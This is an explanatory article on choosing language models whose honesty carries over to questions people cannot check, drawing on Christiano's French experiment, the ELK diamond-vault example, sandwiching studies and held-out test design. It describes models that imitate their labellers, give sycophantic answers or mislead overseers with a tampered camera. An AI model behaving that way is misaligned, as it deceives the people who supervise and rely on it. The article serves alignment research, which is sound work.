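# Choosing AI models whose honesty carries over to questions people cannot check

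## The problem of answers that people cannot check

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then adjust them using answers that people write, rate or compare, which depends on those people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Where they can't, training rewards whatever they accept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point to two known results: models that repeat the mistakes a human would make, and models that write false claims which people rate highly. They think the problem may get worse as models take on work that people are less able to judge. One proposed remedy is to train several models, test each on harder questions that the developers kept out of training, and use only a model that passes.

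In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) proposed a small version of the problem that researchers could study immediately. A model has learned to predict sentences in both English and French, but without any large set of translations. People who read only English want to question it about French sentences. They might ask why a certain verb form would be a grammatical error, what *défendre* means in a sentence, or whether the speaker seems angry or sad. They can check the answers about grammar in a textbook and those about meaning in a dictionary, but to check the answers about tone they have only the literal meanings of the words.

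The model has information about tone, because it uses connotations to predict the next word. A letter that has turned bitter, for example, continues differently from a cheerful one. So if the model answers badly about tone, a lack of information is probably not the whole explanation. This makes tone a useful test of whether a model that accurately reports its information about grammar and vocabulary will do the same for tone. Bilingual speakers can settle that afterwards by grading the answers.

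Christiano meant the French model as a stand-in for an AI that has built up knowledge beyond any human's, but he worried that honesty might be easier to learn about French than about subjects no human understands. The model's training text already contains people answering questions about French honestly, and very little convincing bluff about French. He suggested that a fairer test would be a program that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, and has to explain the state of play without being trained on text about the game.

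### Honest answers and truthful answers

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has general abilities, on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Here the examples are questions with answers that labellers have supplied or approved. A labeller is a person, with or without tools such as a dictionary, whose judgement serves as the training signal. A question is checkable if the available labellers can judge its answer reliably. Held-out questions are those that developers keep out of training and use only to measure the model afterwards.

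It is easy to run together two things that one might want from the answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate them formally. Suppose a question asks for the value of some variable Y. The answer y is truthful if Y = y in the world. It is honest if no other value is more probable by the model's own lights, given what the model has observed:

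Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr stands for the model's beliefs and not for the real frequencies. If the French model gives a probability of 0.6 to "the writer is angry" and 0.4 to "the writer is joking", then "angry" is the honest answer, even if the writer was in fact joking. If the model answered "joking" with those same beliefs, and the writer was in fact joking, its answer would be truthful by luck and dishonest all the same.

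Developers can't see a model's beliefs directly, so they mostly score answers for truth. This has some justification, because Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a model with enough ability and information gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones. Below that level, honest and truthful answers can differ, and an experiment in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) suggests that the difference matters for training. The researchers trained a model to admit, when asked a second time, whether its previous answer had been true. They picked hard exam questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70 per cent of the time, so it could fairly be said to believe that answer. When the training labels followed the correct answers and contradicted the model's belief, its honesty mostly failed to carry over to other settings. Labels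 that followed the belief and contradicted the facts restored much, but not all, of the carry-over. If this holds more widely, a checkable question teaches honesty well only when the model believes the answer that the labellers approve.

One way to test what a model believes is to record its answer in a neutral setting, then apply pressure and look for a contradiction. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this method in 2026 to help build a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The method catches a model that lies under pressure, but it would miss one that gives the answer its labellers prefer even in a neutral setting, as the model in the French case might.

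Researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), for instance to predict whether a statement is true. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Probes can also generalise poorly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. But probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user.

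### The naive training strategy

The obvious plan is to train the model on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it answers everything else just as honestly. Christiano called this the "naive training strategy" in 2021. In the French case, it means fine-tuning the model on grammar and word meanings and then asking it about tone. Machine-learning researchers call the hoped-for result easy-to-hard generalisation. Canavan and colleagues, for example, trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then measured whether it could tell correct from incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems.

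*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, starts from the same plan. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions, and another part, added later, answers questions about what is really going on. Human labellers can follow what happens when a weak AI runs the vault, but not more complicated plans, so the developers train the question-answering part on the weak AI's scenes and hope that it stays honest when a stronger AI takes over. Friedl and colleagues give a more everyday version, in which a model learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct, and developers then show it code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

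In each of these cases at least two quite different policies fit the training answers perfectly. One is to report what the model believes, and a model that does this on every question is an honest reporter. The other is to give the answer that the labellers would accept, and a model that does this is a labeller imitator. (In the literature the honest reporter also goes by "intended policy" or "direct translator", and the labeller imitator by "instrumental policy", "human simulator" or "evaluation simulator".)

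The everyday French expression *C'est du joli !* literally means something like "that's pretty", but people say it in reproach, when they find a mess or hear of bad behaviour. A labeller who looks the words up one by one would wrongly take it for praise.

| Question about *C'est du joli !* | Can the labellers check? | Honest reporter | Labeller imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the verb singular or plural? | Yes, with a grammar book | Singular | Singular |
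| What does *joli* ordinarily mean? | Yes, with a dictionary | Pretty | Pretty |
| Is the speaker pleased or annoyed? | No | Annoyed | Pleased |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* draws the same contrast using the vault. The camera shows a diamond on its pedestal in two worlds, but the diamond is really there in only one of them. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the labeller imitator answers yes in both worlds, because a person watching the screen would. The honest reporter answers yes only in the world where the diamond is really there, and no in the other.

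Both models may understand the situation equally well. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the honest reporter takes the full internal picture that the system uses for its predictions, including the tampered camera, and translates it into human concepts, so its answer is what the labeller should believe. The labeller imitator takes only what a human would get to see and answers with what the labeller would conclude from it.

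Imitation does not require scheming either. Christiano thought that a model could learn to tell people what they want to hear without planning long-term or understanding its own training, so he expected to see simple forms of this tendency well before any model deceived its developers strategically. He did not expect it in GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model he had in mind for the French experiment.

The two policies score identically on the training questions, so the scores are no reason to prefer either. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based on behaviour alone can rule out the imitator with certainty. Which policy the model learns depends on which is easier to reach through training.

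### Why honesty might carry over, and why it might not

The case for optimism is that honest reporting may be the simplest rule for a model to learn. A model that predicts French well already contains the information it needs about tone. It still has to express that information in English, but training on grammar and vocabulary has already given it much of that ability. Reporting what it takes to be true then works for every question, whereas imitating the labellers requires modelling them, including their reference books and blind spots. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, and Christiano reported that a large share of the optimists he had talked to in machine learning expected some strategy of this kind to work once models were capable enough.

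In the comments under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano narrowed the claim, which makes it easier to defend. He thought a model's reports were more likely to generalise than its decisions, because translating from the model's picture of the world into the questioner's is the same task whatever the subject. Good decisions follow no common rule, so a model trained to make easy ones well may have learned little that helps with hard ones.

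Mistakes in the labels strongly favour imitation over honest reporting. Suppose the English readers' dictionary gives a wrong sense for some French word, and they mark answers by it every time. The honest reporter loses marks on that word and the imitator doesn't. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the labellers make mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, then every model that does as well as possible by the labellers' feedback, in any circumstances, is an imitator. The mistakes have to be predictable because a model can't gain by trying to predict random slips. But human errors are often systematic, and a large set of human labels will probably contain some that are.

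A model that already predicts people can also reuse that ability to answer questions. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, compares two programs that share the same knowledge of the world and the same reasoning, and differ only in the last step. The honest program needs a complete map between its internal statements and natural language. The imitating program can treat the question as a string of characters, look up its prediction of a human's reply, and output that. Christiano illustrated the difference with invented figures. If the shared knowledge takes a trillion bits to specify, the honest last step might add 10,000 bits and the imitating one only 1,000. Training that favours simpler programs would then tend to produce the imitating one.

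Hubinger didn't regard this as decisive, because any model of the world that includes people must contain a good deal of information about how they use language. An honest program could use that information too, which might cancel the imitator's advantage. He saw two ways this could fail. The model might represent people at the level of neurons, which would give the honest program no vocabulary to use. Or it might represent people's use of language together with their biases, so that a program using that representation would repeat their mistakes and be no more truthful than the imitator. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how a trained network represents the people it predicts, which we can't determine in advance from an argument about simplicity.

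A sceptic in the same discussion objected to considering only two policies, arguing that the training answers are consistent with complete honesty, with coherent answers that are often wrong, and with every degree of inaccuracy in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent is hard and requires a model to understand what the words mean to people, which leaves far fewer ways of being wrong than it might seem. He thought the French experiment had about a 50 per cent chance of a strong positive result, while the sceptic thought a negative result was more than 80 per cent likely. Both were offhand guesses made in 2021, but they show how little informed people could settle by theory alone.

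### Selecting instead of hoping

Developers can act without resolving any of this. If training sometimes produces an honest reporter and sometimes a labeller imitator, they can train more than one model and examine the results. In the French case, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train several candidates on the checkable questions, those on grammar and word meanings. The candidates might differ in their random starting values, in the order of the training examples or in the training method.
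2. Put to each candidate a set of harder questions kept back from training. Here these are questions about tone, which bilingual speakers have answered.
3. Reject every candidate that fails.
4. If none is left, train more candidates and test those.
5. Deploy one that passes, and put to it the questions that nobody can check.

The bilingual speakers' answers must be used only for validation, that is, to accept or reject finished models, and never for training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates why. Someone who needs a French speaker can ask people to translate a phrase, and the first who manages it does speak French. If Bob instead puts up a poster promising a million pounds to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French, a passer-by who speaks no French can get the sentence from ChatGPT and take the money. The test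 was a fair sign of the ability until Bob announced a reward for passing it. Training a model on the bilingual speakers' answers would likewise make the tone questions an unreliable test.

The procedure assumes that some of the candidates are honest reporters, that the test distinguishes them from the others, and that the test resembles the questions that matter.

If every candidate is an imitator, rejecting candidates spends money without finding an honest one. The theorem on learnable mistakes describes such a case, in which training on the labels turns every sufficiently capable model into an imitator, so training a hundred more on the same labels would not help. The base rate, which is the share of honest reporters among the candidates before any testing, therefore depends a good deal on how accurate the checkable answers are.

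A test separates the candidates only on questions that the English readers would get wrong and the bilingual speakers would get right. Many questions about tone don't meet this condition. If a French letter opens with the words for "I am furious", an English reader needs only a dictionary to understand the tone, so both kinds of model will give the same answer. Questions about irony and understatement are more useful, but they are also difficult, so an honest reporter with a weak grasp of irony may fail and be rejected along with the imitators.

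Resemblance is the hardest of the three to check. A candidate might have learned to give the answers that a bilingual speaker would accept, and it would then pass every question that bilingual speakers had graded. It would differ from an honest reporter only on sentences that the bilingual speakers misread, such as those in a regional slang none of them knows. If the developers need help with those sentences, they cannot tell from a pass on the tone test which of the two they have deployed.

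## Building a test from questions that only better labellers can answer

Developers can't test a model on questions that nobody can answer, so they need substitutes, such as the questions about tone in the French case.

### A grid with one cell left out of training

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano drew the French experiment as a grid. The columns are kinds of knowledge, and the two rows are using that knowledge to predict text and reporting it accurately when asked.

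| | Grammar | Word meanings | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Reports it accurately | Trained | Trained | ? |

Training fills five of the cells, and the experiment shows whether the sixth comes with them. Christiano credited the idea to a talk by the AI researcher John Schulman, who suggested that models may generalise more readily when they only have to fill in a missing cell of this kind. (Christiano also considered an extra row, in which labellers train the model to give answers about tone that at least look plausible.)

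The top row shows that the model has some information about tone. But that information will be incomplete, and tone may be harder than grammar, so a lower score on tone proves little by itself. Christiano therefore recommended comparing two models on the same column, one trained with that column and one without it. For example, a model trained on bilingual speakers' answers might get 85 per cent of tone questions right, while a model trained only on grammar and word meanings gets 70 per cent (these figures are invented). The 15-point gap is a rough measure of what failed to carry over, though some of it may be knowledge of tone that the first model gained from its extra training. The first model is only for comparison. Its training questions must be different from the test questions, and the developers should never deploy it.

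Developers could also divide the columns in other ways. They could train on questions about German and Spanish and hold out French, train on sentences at or below an American eighth-grade reading level and hold out college-level ones, or train on fiction and news and hold out informal dialogue. Christiano wasn't sure which split to try first, and he doubted that splitting by grammar, meaning and tone was best. He thought that if the results differed between splits, it would be valuable to find out why.

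### Four tiers of difficulty

The split that ultimately matters is between questions people can answer and questions they can't. Christiano drew a second grid for this split, with four columns. The table below lists the columns, with examples from the French case and how a developer choosing between models would use each one.

| Kind of question | French example | Use in selection |
|---|---|---|
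| People can answer quickly | Is the verb singular or plural? | Training |
| People can answer with careful thought | Which dictionary sense of this word fits the sentence? | Training |
| Careful people make mistakes, but a really thorough analysis can catch them | Is the writer being ironic? | Held-out test |
| People never get the right answer | What does this slang convey, if no available speaker knows it? | The purpose of the whole exercise |

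In Christiano's grid, training covers the first three of the four tiers. Developers who use selection instead keep the third tier out of training and use it for validation, which shows them how each candidate handles at least one step beyond its labels. A candidate that imitates the ordinary labellers should fail on the third tier, though one that imitates the thorough analysis would still pass.

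To find third-tier questions, developers can have both the ordinary labellers and the thorough process answer a large batch of hard questions, and keep those on which the two differ. Suppose they agree on 800 questions out of 1,000. If the thorough process's answers are treated as correct, a model that perfectly imitated the ordinary labellers would score 80 per cent on the whole batch, which might look respectable, but zero on the 200 questions that were kept.

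This filter concentrates the thorough process's mistakes. If that process is wrong on 20 of the 1,000 questions, and the ordinary labellers are right on those 20, all 20 end up among the 200. The error rate rises from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, and an honest reporter loses marks on every one of those questions.

Even expert answer keys can have error rates much higher than 2 per cent. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians for the research group Epoch AI. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. An update the following month, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 per cent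 of the problems. This is an example of the third tier, because a more thorough analysis caught mistakes that careful people had made and other careful people had mostly missed. It also suggests that developers should be wary of treating any current answer key as final.

### A few large jumps

Christiano thought that experiments with three to five categories of question were a better model of the problem than experiments with many, because developers who want answers on the fourth tier face only a few jumps: from quick answers to careful ones, from careful ones to thorough analysis, and then beyond what people can do. A test could instead use a thousand categories, training on 999 and holding out the last. Machine-learning systems usually generalise better after training on many varied, similar examples, so a model that has learned to answer honestly about the vocabulary of 999 trades will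 probably do the same for one more. But success on that test is little evidence that the model would answer honestly on questions of a new kind.

With so few jumps, adding questions has limited value. Ten thousand questions about irony would measure very precisely how a candidate does on irony, but they would still be evidence about a single jump. Developers can get somewhat more evidence by training on the first tier alone and testing on the second and third, to see whether a training method that works across one jump also works across the next. Variety within a tier might help too. Christiano suggested checking whether a wider range of easy-reading questions improves results at college level.

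### Weaker people supervise and experts grade

Researchers who study how people can supervise capable AI systems use a similar arrangement, called sandwiching. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes choosing tasks at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group then tries to get the model to perform as well as it would have with the stronger group's help. In one example, people who can't program supervise a model that writes code. In another, which is close to the French case, people who are fluent in one language and have only a dictionary for the other supervise a model that translates. In the comments, Cotra agreed that the experts should be "completely and totally absent" from the training.

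Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it does the task well, and experts then grade the result. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method of supervision and run the inner loop again. The aim is a method reliable enough that the inner loop succeeds on the first attempt without experts, because no experts will be available for the questions that matter most.

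Their own experiment was a simplified version, in which people could talk to a model but not retrain it. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, people got 57 per cent of the exam questions and 49 per cent of the story questions right. The model alone scored 66 and 67 per cent at best, and people using the model scored 75 and 77 per cent. Earlier estimates put experts at about 90 per cent on the exam questions and readers with no time limit at about 94 per cent on the story questions.

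The time limit is useful for building a held-out test because it turns ordinary readers into weak labellers, while readers who have had time to finish the story provide the trusted answer. No specialists are needed. But the people who take part must actually be weak labellers. Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five participants in each group because those two scored 84 and 89 per cent unaided, above the model's best score. This preserved the design but introduced a selection effect, which the researchers acknowledged. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't happen with questions that nobody can answer.

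The assisted answers were still overconfident. Combining the four participants' votes on the exam questions gave 84 answers the highest possible confidence, but only 81 per cent of them were right. Some participants had accepted false claims from the model because the claims sounded plausible. Developers who used such answers as training labels would reward models for saying things that convince people.

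*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that later work has found the benefit of human-AI teams depends heavily on the task, but researchers still use sandwiching. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the weak supervisors are users who want a piece of software but can neither fully specify it nor check the result, and experts judge how closely the output matches what the users intended. Researchers use sandwiching to grade supervision methods rather than finished models, but choosing a model requires the same kind of question and the same separation between the people who train and the people who grade.

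### Measuring the gap between experts and non-experts

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, shows how to measure whether such a gap exists. Specialists wrote the questions so that searching the web would not be enough to answer them. Other specialists, who held or were working towards PhDs in the same field, then tried to answer them. Highly skilled people from outside the field also tried, with unrestricted web access, and spent more than half an hour on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the specialists got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after excluding clear mistakes they identified in retrospect. The outsiders got 34 per cent right, about nine points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

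The harder subset, GPQA Diamond, contains the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This is nearly the filter described above, and it takes a lot of work because the writers had to produce more than two questions for each one that passed.

A question that most outsiders get wrong won't necessarily expose a model that imitates its labellers. If three outsiders choose three different wrong answers, there is no shared mistake for a model to learn, so it is hard to predict an imitator's answer. *C'est du joli !* is a better test question because people who rely on a dictionary all misread it in the same way. Anyone adapting GPQA for this purpose would want to keep each outsider's answers and favour questions where the outsiders chose the same wrong one.

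Current models outscore the specialists. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on the Diamond questions when GPQA first appeared. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3 per cent, getting about seven questions wrong. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page, last updated in September 2026, because it has stopped running the questions on new models.

GPQA therefore no longer sandwiches the best models, but it may still be useful for testing honesty. If developers fine-tuned one of these models on outsiders' labels and it began to give the outsiders' most common wrong answers, lack of ability would be an unlikely explanation. However, the model might remember the published answers, which could make it look more honest than it would be on new questions.

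### When labellers disagree

Only some disputed questions have a right answer. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people with experience of labelling projects. They identify five sources of trouble, and the table applies four of them to a test on French.

| Source | Example | Is there a right answer to test against? |
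|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired grader reads *il n'y a plus de pain* as "there is more bread" instead of "there is no more bread" | Yes, after correction |
| Ambiguous wording | "Is the writer serious?" could mean "not joking" or "solemn" | Yes, after rewording the question |
| Missing information | The whole text is "Bravo !", with no sign of what has just happened | Not from the text alone |
| Differing values | Is this letter too rude to send to a colleague? | No single one |

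The fifth source is the labeller's identity, which matters when an answer should come from a certain kind of person. For example, labels written by an AI are the wrong evidence of what people prefer. They would also be risky in an honesty test if the AI makes the same mistakes as the candidate models.

Ambiguous wording can be hard to tell from missing information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", where labellers may mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation. A clearer instruction settles which label to use. But when a text contains a slur that its targets have reclaimed, no instruction will let a labeller decide whether it is hate speech, because that depends on who wrote it. Developers can add the missing facts or drop the question. If they add facts, they need to give them to the model too. Otherwise a grader who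 knows what happened before "Bravo !" will fail an honest model that could only guess.

When people disagree about a question because their values differ, developers can sometimes ask a related question that has a factual answer. For example, instead of asking whether a letter is too rude, they could ask whether most French office workers would call it rude, which a survey could establish. The new question is narrower, and a model that answers it honestly might still slant its answer to the original one.

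The initial rate of disagreement is a poor guide to how many questions a test will have to drop. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, labellers gave identical answers for between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on what they were labelling. After they reviewed the disagreements, corrected errors and set aside answers that differed without contradicting each other, agreement was at least 72 per cent on everything they labelled. Most of the remaining disputes were subjective, and in these the labellers usually accepted that the other reading was valid. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Sandri and colleagues, which divided disagreements into four similar types and also found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about offensive language. Values probably matter less in physics or programming, so a test in those fields should lose fewer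 questions to subjective disagreement.

High agreement doesn't make an answer correct either. If every English reader takes *C'est du joli !* for praise, they agree perfectly and are all wrong. Harvey and colleagues recommend giving the same labeller the same question again some time later. Someone who slipped at random will often answer differently the second time, while someone with a settled opinion will repeat it. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 report such a check. Repeating the question wouldn't catch a settled mistake, so it can't replace a better-informed labeller.

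A developer who discards every question with low agreement will also discard the third tier, since ordinary labellers and experts differ on those questions. A better approach is to measure agreement among the experts alone, and keep the questions on which they agree with one another but differ from ordinary labellers.

### Counting only clear differences

Marking answers one by one also creates problems when the answers are sentences. Many wordings may be correct, and graders who reward the one closest to their own favour a model that is good at predicting graders. In the comments under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano described a rule for avoiding this in training. Labellers compare two answers and say only whether one is unambiguously worse. Training then penalises a model only when it gives the unambiguously worse answer.

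The same rule works for a held-out test. Suppose one candidate describes the tone of a French letter as annoyed, another as exasperated and a third as pleased. Bilingual graders can confidently rule out "pleased", but they might argue at length about the other two. Under the rule, the third candidate loses and the first two tie. An honest reporter then loses marks only when the graders are confident and wrong, instead of whenever its wording differs from theirs.

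The rule makes the test less sensitive because it drops the questions graders are least sure about, which tend to be the hardest. The test also needs a reference answer in each comparison. If two candidates both mistake an ironic letter for praise, comparing them only with each other would not reveal the mistake. Christiano thought the training version still had many problems, and he wasn't sure they could be solved.

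### Answers from proofs, events and measurements

Some questions can get a trusted answer without anyone having to judge that answer. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a proof assistant called Lean to test AI models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. To solve a problem, an AI must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3 per cent).

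These conjectures began as fourth-tier questions, and a proof lets labellers answer them. To use them in an honesty test, developers could ask each candidate model whether it thinks a conjecture is true, record the answers, and grade them when a proof or a refutation is found. Easier conjectures will tend to be resolved first, though, so the test would still lean towards easier questions. Someone must also check that the formal statement of each conjecture means what the mathematicians intended.

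Forecasts get their answers from events. Developers ask for the probability that something will happen, and then wait. A single result settles very little, because an honest forecast of 70 per cent should fail three times in ten. Over n unrelated questions with the same probability p, the share that come true will typically fall within

√(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. If the model's beliefs are well calibrated and it gives 70 per cent where the labellers would say 40, then 100 questions leave a typical error of about 5 points and separate the two easily. If the figures are 55 and 50 per cent, it takes about 400 questions before the 5-point difference is even twice the typical error. The events must also come after the model's training text ends, and most developers can't wait years for them.

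Measurement is often quicker. A programmer can run the code, a chemist can test the compound, and in the Alignment Research Center's example, someone can walk into the vault to see whether the diamond is there. But some measurements are dangerous or too expensive, and a sensor's reading can't be trusted if the AI could have tampered with the sensor. Tests can also miss faults that appear only under rare conditions.

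People with narrow expertise can sometimes help even when no one knows the full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers multiple-choice questions that span several fields, where an expert can only rule out the option belonging to their own. A heart specialist, say, might be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. Suppose that each question has K options and the experts rule out one wrong option, equally likely to be any of the K − 1. If a model's accuracy is a, it will choose the ruled-out option on a share q = (1 − a)/(K − 1) of the questions. Turning this round gives

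a = 1 − (K − 1)q.

Suppose each question has four options, experts have ruled out one wrong option, and a model picks that option 10 per cent of the time. If the model picks each of the other two wrong options just as often, it is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so its estimated accuracy is 70 per cent. This estimate is noisier than one from full answers, and it is too high if experts mostly rule out options that no model would choose.

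These methods work well for questions about definite facts, but less well for questions about what a remark implied, why someone acted as they did, or whether a plan has a drawback that no one thought to measure. Developers may want honest answers to these questions most. A candidate model could be honest about theorems and still tell its labellers what they want to hear about someone's motives, so a test that includes only questions about definite facts leaves a large gap.

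### What good labels cost

Good labels take a lot of time and money. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Most people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between good labels and cheap, weak ones. They set notional prices of $1 for a good (correct) label and $0.10 for a weak label produced by a small language model, though they expected good labels to cost orders of magnitude more in the cases of real interest. They fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the good ones, and tested it on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. The table gives the best average accuracy for this method at each budget.

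| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a very small budget and buying only good ones worked best on a large budget, but a mixture was better in between. At $257, nine in ten labels were weak, but they were so cheap that they took up only about half the spending. Adding two worked examples to each prompt raised accuracy by as much as 5 points at the same budget. Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92 per cent on exam questions after fine-tuning on about ten good examples, though other differences in how OpenAI trains its models may have contributed.

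These results can't tell a developer how to split a budget when the goal is honesty. Mallen and Belrose measured accuracy, and they used their good labels for training. In selection, a good label can go into training or into the test, but not both. Cheap training labels may save money and still do harm, because predictable mistakes in them reward imitation and so probably reduce the share of honest reporters among the candidates. A developer might accept a smaller test in exchange for cleaner training labels. The test answers at least go further than they first appear to, since one multiple-choice answer can grade any number of candidates, whereas written answers need a fresh look each time. (Training the extra candidates is a separate expense.)

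More recent work tries to learn more from each hour of an expert's time. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) deals with tasks that have no objective check and that only a few people are qualified to judge. The experts write detailed comments as well as giving scores. The paper reports that reward models, which learn to predict the expert's scores, were much less robust when they learned from the scores alone. The expert in these experiments was a strong language model, so we don't yet know how much human experts' comments would help.

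### Questions that the training text has already answered

Most of the tests in this section share a weakness. Before fine-tuning, a language model reads a huge amount of text, including explanations of French sentences, worked answers to science exams and discussions of stories. This is why Christiano worried that honesty about French might be too easy to learn. A model might pass the tone test by relying on those examples, then fail on questions that no one has ever answered, because the text contains no examples of them. Bowman and colleagues raised a similar concern about multiple-choice questions, which are common on the web, as did Mallen and Belrose about the language tasks they used.

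A failure on French would therefore be more informative than a success. The conditions favour honesty, so if a model still told English readers what they expected to hear, developers would have good reason to doubt its honesty elsewhere. A success would not show how much the training text had contributed. Christiano nevertheless thought that a good result on French would be surprising and interesting, and that researchers could then move on to harder cases.

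His remedy, as in the StarCraft example, is to use a subject the model has learned by doing and never read about. Suppose developers train one model both to play the board game Go and to answer questions in English. They fine-tune it to say whether a group of stones is alive or dead and which stone breaks a ladder (a chase across the board), then hold out questions about what it expects its opponent to do. The model needs good information about all of this to play well. Weak players can supply the training labels and strong players the trusted answers, and the developers can settle some questions by playing the game out.

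The developers would have to remove the large amount of writing about Go from the text that the model reads. They would also have to make sure that the model can use what it knows from playing Go to answer questions in English. A model that learned Go and English without linking them might answer badly because it couldn't draw on that knowledge, and this failure would look much like dishonesty on the test.

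## How trained candidates differ in what they do on unfamiliar questions

Selection is useful only if candidates that all do well on the checkable questions differ in whether they answer harder ones honestly.

Developers can vary at least five things: the random seed, the training data, the training method and its settings, the point at which they stop training, and the base model they start from. The seed is the easiest to change. It is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights (the adjustable numbers in a network). The clearest result on seeds comes from a now-obsolete model.

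### A hundred runs of the same training

BERT is a small language model that Google released in 2018, and researchers mostly fine-tuned it to classify text. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of it on the same data. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

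The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. A model can do well on ordinary examples by answering yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The nurse thanked the cook" and "The cook thanked the nurse". A separate set of questions, called HANS, contains many such pairs. It works much like a held-out harder test, although it tests grammar rather than honesty.

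On the ordinary test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two gave the same answer to 93 per cent of the questions on average. On the HANS pairs where the two sentences share words but the shortcut gives the wrong answer, scores ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. The table breaks these pairs down by type, with an invented example of each.

| Type of pair | Example where the first sentence doesn't imply the second | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
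|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the cook / The cook thanked the nurse | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase | The guest beside the cook saw the nurses / The nurses saw the cook | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The cook met the guest who the nurse knew / The guest met the nurse | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | The cook met the guest and the nurse / The guest met the nurse | 12% | 45% | 72% |
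| Passive | The cook was thanked by the nurse / The cook thanked the nurse | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies weren't guessing, because every copy also got at least 93 per cent right on the matching pairs where the answer was yes. So although even the best scores look poor beside the 50 per cent that guessing would get, a copy that scored 55 per cent was making some use of word order, while one that scored 5 per cent was making almost none.

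The best of the 100 copies scored well above the average of 28 per cent, but a developer who picked it still could not have relied on it. Selection would not have helped with passives, because even the best copy scored only 4 per cent. Scores in the other main categories of HANS also varied much less between copies. So the choice of seed can matter a great deal for one kind of unfamiliar question and hardly at all for another, even within a single test.

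### Equal scores can hide different rules

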